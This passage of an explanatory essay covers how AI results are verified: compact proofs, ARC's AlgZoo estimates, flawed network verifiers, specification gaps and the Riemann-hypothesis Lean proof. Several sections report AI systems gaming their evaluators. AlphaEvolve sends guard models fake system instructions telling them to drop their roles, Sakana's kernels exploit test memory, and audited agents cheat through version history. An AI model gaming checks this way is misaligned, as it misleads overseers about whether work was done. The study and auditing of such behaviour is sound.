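This structure reduces the number of cases to check. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the network is right on two simpler lists, it is also right on certain mixtures of them. Checking lists that contain only 30, 7 and one of the other two numbers is enough to prove that the network is right on [18, 15, 30, 7]. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by treating all numbers well below the largest as a single group and assuming they have the worst possible effect on the output.

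| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Replace two components with rough approximations | 4 million | 0.0003% |

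The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more. The guarantee in the fourth row is weak because its proof, like interval arithmetic, takes the worst case of each part separately.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because Gross and colleagues proved that their calculation never overstates accuracy, whatever the network's weights. A wrong explanation leads to a low guarantee, just as a checker rejects an answer with a bad certificate. The guarantee can also be used to judge how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs of similar length, those for networks that followed the simple pattern more closely tended to give higher guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact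 proofs to measure how accurate and simple any explanation of this kind is.

The main obstacle is the part of the network's behavior that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. In Gross and colleagues' networks, combining the worst cases of several small errors gave a limit so far above the actual error that the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. Their networks also had only one layer, and errors can compound more in larger ones.

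### AlgZoo and mechanistic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, now works on the less demanding goal of deducing an estimate of a model's accuracy from its weights, without sampling its behaviour. Unlike a proof, this "mechanistic estimate" may assume that unexplained errors behave typically, so it can be wrong.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights for practising this. ARC has spent longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each reads the list one number at a time and keeps a few internal numbers, *h*, which it updates by

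*h* ← ReLU(*Wh* + *vx*),

where *x* is the next number, and *W* and *v* contain weights. At the end, it computes a score for each position from *h* and picks the highest.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers, so its task is to find the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand. After the first number *x*₀, this version's two internal numbers are ReLU(*x*₀) and ReLU(−*x*₀). After the second number *x*₁, they are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). For the list [3, 5], these final values are 2 and 0. The first position's score is the first internal number minus the second, which is 2, and the second position's score is −2. The network therefore picks the first position, which correctly identifies 3 as the smaller number.

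The trained network is almost the same. The difference between its two scores is always *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, errors in the coefficients are harmless as long as the correct one is larger. In the other two, which contain the inputs with *x*₀ = *x*₁, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048.

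That small difference tilts the boundary between the two answers. In each of the two regions, the true boundary and the network's are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart, and the network is wrong only between them. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about

(2 × 1/4,096)/(2π) ≈ 1/13,000.

The calculated failure rate is very close to the measured one. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of tests to be as precise. The explanation also shows that this network fails only when the two numbers are almost equal, so an overseer can use it to judge whether a particular answer is reliable.

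### Surprise accounting

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether an explanation is complete. It measures surprise in bits, so a check with an even chance of passing adds one bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2^11 chance adds 11. The total includes the surprises within the explanation and any surprise about the model's accuracy that remains given the explanation. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model, which is at most the number of bits needed to store its weights.

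For the 10-weight network, ARC counted:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four harmless regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two

The total is 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimization involved, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. A list of 10,000 correct answers, each of which had an even chance of being wrong, would be a far worse explanation because it would require 10,000 bits.

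The next network has 32 weights, handles lists of three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Even at this size, checking every region separately would make the explanation too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries to cover several regions at once. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

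### The 432-weight challenge

The third network has 432 weights and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It has 16 neurons and updates them ten times, so there could be as many as 2^160 cases.

ARC looked for features instead and found that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. Others track the largest number with a different position excluded. This is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is excluded. For example, removing the 9 from [4, 9, 7] lowers the maximum to 7. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate.

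But this accounts for only five of the trained network's 16 neurons, and the descriptions of those five are only approximate. Most of the others have many connections and no clear role. ARC could not use this partial understanding to produce a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

ARC's challenge is therefore to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to match because running the network on 10,000 random lists takes only about 29 million multiplications and gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks. A method that always answered "95.3%" would do badly on this test, even though it would be exactly right about the original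 network.

ARC conjectures that such a method exists for any network, given suitable advice about the network's structure, and says that finding one for this network would be a major breakthrough. The weight-based method of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues so far works well only on networks with random weights. A method that worked on trained networks would be most useful for failures too rare to find by sampling.

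A few lines of ordinary code can find the second-largest number perfectly by keeping track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions. Knowing such a method helped ARC, because it made running maxima a natural thing to look for in the network. Nanda and colleagues could likewise use the mathematics of circles, and Liu and colleagues knew the formulas for ellipses and forces before they searched for them. For film ratings or ten-day weather forecasts, nobody knows of readable code that performs as well as the best models, so researchers would have to recognise an algorithm that no one has written down.

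## When the checker or the specification is wrong

Every method of verification replaces trust in the model with trust in something else. This is usually a good exchange, because a checker is much simpler than a model. A SAT solver's certificate has to be checked by a program, which must itself be trusted. A proof about a network depends on the verifier's arithmetic, a measured failure rate depends on the test problems, and all three methods depend on the specification. The checker may have a bug, or it may correctly enforce a specification that leaves something out. An AI system that searches for high scores may find either fault before people do.

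### Network verifiers that gave wrong answers

Network verifiers often try to prove that a network is robust, meaning that it gives the same label to every input within a set distance of a starting input. The verifiers themselves are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer to many of the hardest problems. When verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerances, the organizers of their annual competition take a majority vote. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, the organizers treat the network as robust.

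*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents 225 problems designed to have known answers. Some of the networks use pairs of neurons with inputs such as 1 + 5*x* and 1 − 5*x*, for *x* between −1 and 1. Either input can be negative, but they always add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately cannot rule out that both outputs are zero, so it needs more computation to prove a fact that follows from simple algebra.

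All 225 networks were meant to be robust, but three of the five verifiers reported counterexamples: Marabou five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. In some problems, they calculated the exact distance at which the classification could first change, then asked whether the network was robust within 99.9% of that distance. A verifier that treats a near-tie as a change wrongly reports a counterexample.

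Those errors were false alarms. Certifying a network that is not robust is more dangerous, and the researchers found a bug of this kind in separate tests on networks with known counterexamples. To certify a network on an image of a 7, a verifier must show that no small change to the image makes the network classify it as any other digit. With one preprocessing step switched on, a popular verifier checked the other digits in turn but seemed to return only the last result. If a small change could make the network classify the 7 as a 3 but not as a 9, the verifier could report that no counterexample existed. The paper doesn't name the verifier, whose developers have fixed the bug.

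Some of the "known" answers are less certain than others. For 22 problems, the researchers searched for a counterexample from 50 starting points and kept each problem if they found none, but a failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists. The exact distances came from an optimization program, so they depend on that program's arithmetic.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) instead hides known counterexamples in its problems. It exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, a verifier that made no false claims on the 225 problems above. The competition has adopted problems of this type. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), all of them had counterexamples that year, so a verifier that reported none probably had a bug. Testers need both kinds of problem, since a verifier that called every network robust would get all 225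 earlier problems right.

### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a slightly different network from the one in use. Proofs often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, which cannot represent 16,777,217. The order of operations can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2^53 + 1) + 1 gives 2^53, while (1 + 1) + 2^53 gives the correct 2^53 + 2.

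Slides from Continental (2025), a car-parts manufacturer, describe networks that use sums like these to detect when they are running on a particular computer, and misbehave only there. A verifier that does its arithmetic differently from that computer can miss the misbehaviour. The slides report that no existing network verifier is sound when rounding is taken into account. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one, but they show that a proof made for one computer may not hold on another.

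Researchers in a neighbouring field have long had methods that account for every rounding error, but *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* notes that these are not yet widespread in network verification. Another option is to verify the code that the computer will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 pieces of neural-network code for testing how well existing software verification tools do this.

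### What a specification leaves out

Even the full specification for sorting, which rules out programs that drop items, can omit something the user expects. Suppose a program sorts people by age, and the input is Ann (30), Bob (25) and Cal (30). The outputs "Bob, Ann, Cal" and "Bob, Cal, Ann" both meet the specification. But the input is in alphabetical order, and the user may expect people of the same age to stay in that order. Merge sort keeps them in order if it takes the item from the first half whenever there is a tie. A faster AI-written replacement could pass every check and still change the order of people of the same age.

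*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) documents a gap of this kind. The paper used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps the highest-scoring versions. One task was to place rectangular tiles on an *n* by *n* grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. For a 36 by 36 grid, the minimum is 45.

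The instructions asked for a method that worked for every *n*, but the score used only perfect squares such as 36 and 49. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares. When the researchers ran one on every grid size, its results on other sizes were inconsistent. The researchers knew the score omitted those sizes, but someone who saw only the score would have thought the task was complete.

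### Searches that exploit the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. Some checkers tested a condition at only a finite set of points when it had to hold everywhere. A network can similarly satisfy an equation only at its training points.

The clearest case was a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind one particular door. A program may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards.

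AlphaEvolve produced a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the models playing the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. Later programs abandoned the logic and sent the guards messages disguised as system instructions, telling them to drop their roles and answer truthfully. The average rose to $110, a perfect score. The researchers could see what had happened by reading the questions and the comments in the code. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the program had solved the puzzle, but the program would fail against guards who followed the rules.

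In a similar game, programs found questions that led a cheap model to reveal a formula it was supposed to keep secret. The researchers then allowed the model to answer only "yes" or "no", but its answers were often wrong.

Code for graphics processors (GPUs) is prone to the same problem because it is usually scored on speed. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced AI-written GPU programs that it said ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside programmers reran the code and found that one program was about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the test code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. In a simple exploit of this kind, a program does nothing and quickly passes the check because the memory reserved for its output still holds the reference program's answer.

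*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that looked for such exploits automatically. One AI agent attacked the checkers, another repaired them, and a third confirmed that legitimate solutions still passed. On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from 62% to zero.

### Why stronger search makes small gaps matter

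Suppose one in a million of the programs an AI system might write gets a top score by exploiting a bug in the checker. Someone who tests ten programs will almost certainly not find one. A search that tries a million at random has a 63% chance of finding one, and one is enough because the search keeps the highest-scoring program. A search guided by the score may find one much sooner if partial exploits also raise the score.

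Repeated attempts also weaken a checker that has no bugs but makes random choices. With twenty rounds, Freivalds' test accepts a wrong matrix product with a probability of at most about one in a million. If a system submits a million wrong products, the chance that the checker accepts at least one can be as high as 61%. Forty rounds reduce that chance to about one in a million. Extra rounds do not help with a bug, because the checker may accept the same wrong answer every time.

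### The audit of the specialist SAT solvers

A valid certificate proves that a SAT solver's answer is right, but it doesn't show how an AI agent produced the solver. In the study by Green and colleagues, an agent could have undermined the experiment by copying an existing solver or looking up the hidden formulas, which are publicly available.

In pilot runs with internet access, the researchers found it nearly impossible to keep information about the hidden formulas from the agents. For the main experiment, they disabled web search and told the agents to stay offline, but left some network access in case the agents needed to install software. None did, and the researchers concluded that full isolation would have been better.

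After the experiment, a language model read the transcripts of all 567 runs for signs of network access, with help from a script that searched for telltale commands. It also checked every solver's code for copies of existing solvers. Each check flagged four runs, with one run in common. A stronger model and then human reviewers confirmed that all seven were invalid. Green and colleagues reran them, and a second audit found no violations in the new runs. They only spot-checked the runs that the model had not flagged, so more than seven of the original runs may have been invalid.

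### How often agents cheat

Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed a task. They counted a pass as cheating only if they found evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited a flaw or misrepresented its work, and that this was relevant to the grade. The table shows results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. A task counts as cheated if the agent cheated in at least one passing run.

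| Model | Passed tasks examined | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many of the cheats used the code's version history, which gave the agents access to the reference solution.

Only passed tasks are counted, so a task drops out if a model stops cheating and fails it. This doesn't fully explain the drop in cheating among the newest models, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. The models did not all run under the same conditions, so the table is not a fair ranking of their honesty.

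Cheating rates also depend on the opportunities a test offers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on only 13% of the tasks. An earlier audit that Luo and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because agents could see the scoring code in the first.

Language models made these judgments too. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched all 31. That is encouraging, but by the rule of three it is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. It also leaves out the eight runs on which the researchers disagreed, which were the hard ones to judge.

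### Remedies and their limits

A small, formally verified checker is the best protection against accepting a wrong certificate. But its correctness proof covers only the checker, so it did not cover the dpr-trim bug in the SAT study. A verified checker also does not ensure that a formula describes the right problem. If an engineer leaves a wire out of the formula for a circuit, the certificate may be valid even though the conclusion about the circuit is wrong.

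Using several checkers helps if their errors are independent. If each of three checkers then accepts a wrong answer 1% of the time, all three will accept it about one time in a million, and a majority about three times in 10,000. If they share a bug, three checkers are no better than one. A majority can also outvote the one checker that is right, so disputes are better settled with evidence where possible. For example, anyone can run the network on a claimed counterexample to see whether its answer changes.

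Held-out tests that the AI system can't see catch a program that has only memorized its examples, but they don't catch failures on kinds of input that both they and the original tests leave out. In the tiling problem, holding back some of the perfect squares would not have revealed the failures on other grid sizes.

Exact arithmetic and rigorous bounds prevent a search from exploiting rounding errors, but they can restrict the problem or weaken the result. For a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues avoided rounding by allowing only points with whole-number coordinates, which rules out some arrangements. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The best object it found had an estimated volume of 1.84, but the researchers could guarantee only 1.81, which was still larger than the best earlier candidate's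 volume of about 1.77.

Blocking a known exploit may not be enough. In case studies by Luo and colleagues, a repair could stop the recorded exploit but leave the same secret information available by another route. They therefore ran new agents on each repaired task and audited the new passes. None of the new attempts reached the protected information after the final repairs, but the studies covered only three cases.

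People still have to review the specification. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, makes it the mathematician's job to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. A reviewer can look for useless outputs that the specification accepts, such as an empty list from a sorting program, or ask an AI system to look for them. This works only if the reviewer can recognize a bad output, and someone who had never thought about ties would see nothing wrong with "Bob, Cal, Ann".

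## Does trusting a result require understanding the method?

A cautious overseer might refuse to trust a learned model on principle, with an argument like this:

1. To be justified in trusting a computed result, a person needs either an understood method or an independent reference to compare the result with.
2. A learned model that beats every known algorithm comes with neither.
3. So nobody is justified in trusting its results.

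The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Premise 2 is too broad. If a model beats every known algorithm, those algorithms can't serve as references for checking it, but a tester can still hide known entries of a matrix and compare them with the model's predictions, and a forecaster can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. These checks show how often the model has been right, but they don't supply the right answer to a new problem when the user needs it. So premise 2 is often true of a single new answer but false of the model's record. If a good record can justify trust in a new answer, the argument fails, so most of the dispute is about premise 1.

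### Computations that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called the underlying problem epistemic opacity. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) analyses his definition, under which a process is opaque to people who don't know every step that bears on whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque if human limits mean they could never know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which involve far more arithmetic than anyone could check in a lifetime.

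People trust textbook algorithms without following every step. Merge sort can take nearly 20 million comparisons to sort a million items, and nobody looks through them. People trust the result because an inductive proof covers all the steps at once. Durán and Formanek give a similar example from hardware, in which someone who knows how a half-adder (a circuit that adds two bits) works can then treat it as a single step. Learned models usually lack such shortcuts, which distinguishes them from merge sort better than the number of steps does.

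*In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quotes a 2004 passage in which Humphreys wrote that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". He did not conclude that people should stop trusting simulations.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more practical case for understanding in 2019, arguing that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to read, instead of using a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it, and one that doesn't match must be wrong for some inputs. Her examples include COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well. A defendant who knows the rules can check whether the number of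 past offences was mistyped. That error is much harder to find in a secret score with more than a hundred inputs, however accurate the score is on average.

Rudin's advice has little downside when a readable model is equally accurate. In the cases here, nobody knows of such a model, so insisting on readability means accepting more errors. Rudin could answer that people may not have looked hard enough. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp turned AlphaDev's discovery into a readable method the year after DeepMind published it. But nobody has done the same for a model that makes ten-day weather forecasts, and forecasters have to choose a model now.

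### Reliable but not understood

Durán and Formanek reject premise 1. They start from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable one makes a good cup tomorrow more likely.

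In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, a user can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following the computation, but anyone who calls the simulation reliable has to give reasons. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the account to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI.

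Some of these sources provide less support for a learned model than for a simulation:

- Verification, in their sense, compares a program with the mathematical model it is meant to implement. A network trained on past weather doesn't implement one. Validation, which compares results with measurements, is still possible.
- Robustness analysis looks for a result that differently built models share. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of epidemic simulations, one of which represents individual Italians while the other tracks whole populations. Agreement between learned models can mislead, since several Go programs shared KataGo's blindness to rings.
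- KataGo also had years of success behind it when Wang and colleagues beat it.
- Durán and Formanek themselves consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own.

Without an understanding of the method, trust has to rest mostly on validation, much as trust in drugs rests on clinical trials. The philosopher Alex John London made this comparison in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Trials and experience justified using both. London also pointed out that medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, so a treatment supported by a convincing explanation may be worse than one supported by a good trial.

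The best reply is that a process is only ever reliable for some range of inputs. In the early 1980s, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Decades of success with adults had not revealed the danger. (Neither had Vane's discovery. The warning came from comparing children who fell ill with children who didn't.)

Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. It can be hard to tell which situations are similar. Random numbers and people's ages are both whole numbers, but the sorting model that drops repeated values fails far more often on ages. Someone who knows how the model fails knows that the relevant difference is how often values repeat.

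A reliabilist can answer that the user should test the model again in each new setting. That is good advice if the user notices that the setting has changed and can tolerate the failures that the new tests uncover. So a track record can justify trust without understanding, contrary to premise 1, but only for inputs that resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter.

### The four-colour theorem

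Mathematics looks like the best place to defend premise 1, because readers of a proof can see for themselves that a theorem is true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe proofs as reasons that don't rest on testimony, since a reader can in principle check one without trusting anybody.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which took a computer over a thousand hours to check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing the concept of proof, because no mathematician could review the computer's part. The evidence for that part was a successful computer run, which Tymoczko likened to an experiment.

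One answer is that surveying a proof is only a way to find out whether it is correct, so a machine may do it instead. People are not obviously better at it. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the hand-checked part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem, and they then repaired it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general-purpose proof checker accepted, so nobody has to trust Appel and Haken's programs any more.

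### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no traditional paper. Someone reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 16 years to finish.

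The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had already vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people reported the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared them.
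- Every step is valid, according to several separately written checkers.

The first and third points matter because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but allows the numbers to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

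The fourth point depends on the checkers. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers and others in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem, and con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports repeating the main checks and confirming that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein's team also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote with Claude. Reading that version at ten seconds a line would take 26 working days. A person could therefore survey it, at least in the sense of looking at every line, and still not understand it.

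The Riemann hypothesis is true, and people are justified in believing it even though, as Kevin Buzzard says in a line quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The argument fails on either meaning of "method". If the word means only the way someone or something found the answer, the Riemann proof is a counterexample to premise 1. A defender of premise 1 can reply that people do understand the checker's method. But if "method" also covers ways of checking the answer, premise 2 is false of any model whose answers come with certificates.

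### What mathematicians still want

The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. A mathematician's blog post, *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), disagrees. It argues that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, which was not possible before, and that throwing the proof away would have helped nobody. One reader added that no single person understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, and mathematicians accept that.

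De Toffoli and Duede object that a formal proof may give no insight. But they also describe the standard explanation of why readable proofs can establish theorems despite gaps and small mistakes, which is that somebody could, in principle, turn them into formal proofs. If that explanation is right, a formal proof is at least as good a reason to believe the theorem as a readable one. The missing insight is a real loss, but it doesn't make the theorem any less justified.

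Mathematicians have begun trying to recover a readable argument from the complete proof, which is unreadable, but their accounts so far are incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI systems, relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one necessary bound unproved.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao argues that a correct proof also has to be readable, and that other mathematicians have to absorb it into their own work. The slowest stage is canonicalization, Tao's term for finding a result's most natural form and "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have long given it for solving open problems. *A software infrastructure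 proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) asks in what sense mathematicians collectively know a theorem that none of them has read.

Some reasons for wanting to understand a proof concern the value of mathematics as a human activity, which has no bearing on whether to trust a theorem. Other reasons are practical. The Lean check certifies the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet *L*-functions. It provides no evidence about whether the same idea would work for other functions, but a mathematician who understood the proof could make an informed guess.

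### Two programs with the same test record

Readable code can help in the same way. Suppose a neural network and a page of ordinary code each give a day of the week for any date. A tester runs both on all 72,684 dates from 1901 to 2099, and both are right every time. The ordinary code counts days from a known date and adds a leap day every fourth year.

Reading the code adds nothing to the case for trusting it on the tested dates, but it adds a great deal for later dates. Most years ending in 00 have no leap day. 2000 was an exception, but 2100 will not be. The code has no rule for this, so a reader can predict that it will go wrong on 1 March 2100 and can fix it in a line or two. Nobody can say what the network will do on that date. It might be right, so the readable program isn't necessarily better, but a user can find out in advance where the program stops working.

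That advantage depends on reading the method correctly. People can misread code, and an explanation of a network can pass its tests and still be partly wrong, as the dispute over modular addition suggests.

Now suppose that the two programs split large numbers into smaller factors. The user can check any answer by multiplying the factors, even if that input was never tested. To decide whether the answer is right, they don't need to predict where the network fails or know how either program found the factors. Reading the other program may still show which numbers will take it too long, which matters to someone who must have an answer.

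A ten-day forecast comes with no certificate that proves it correct. A forecaster who relies on a learned model while the climate changes needs to know under what conditions the model stops working, and can't find out by reading a page of code.
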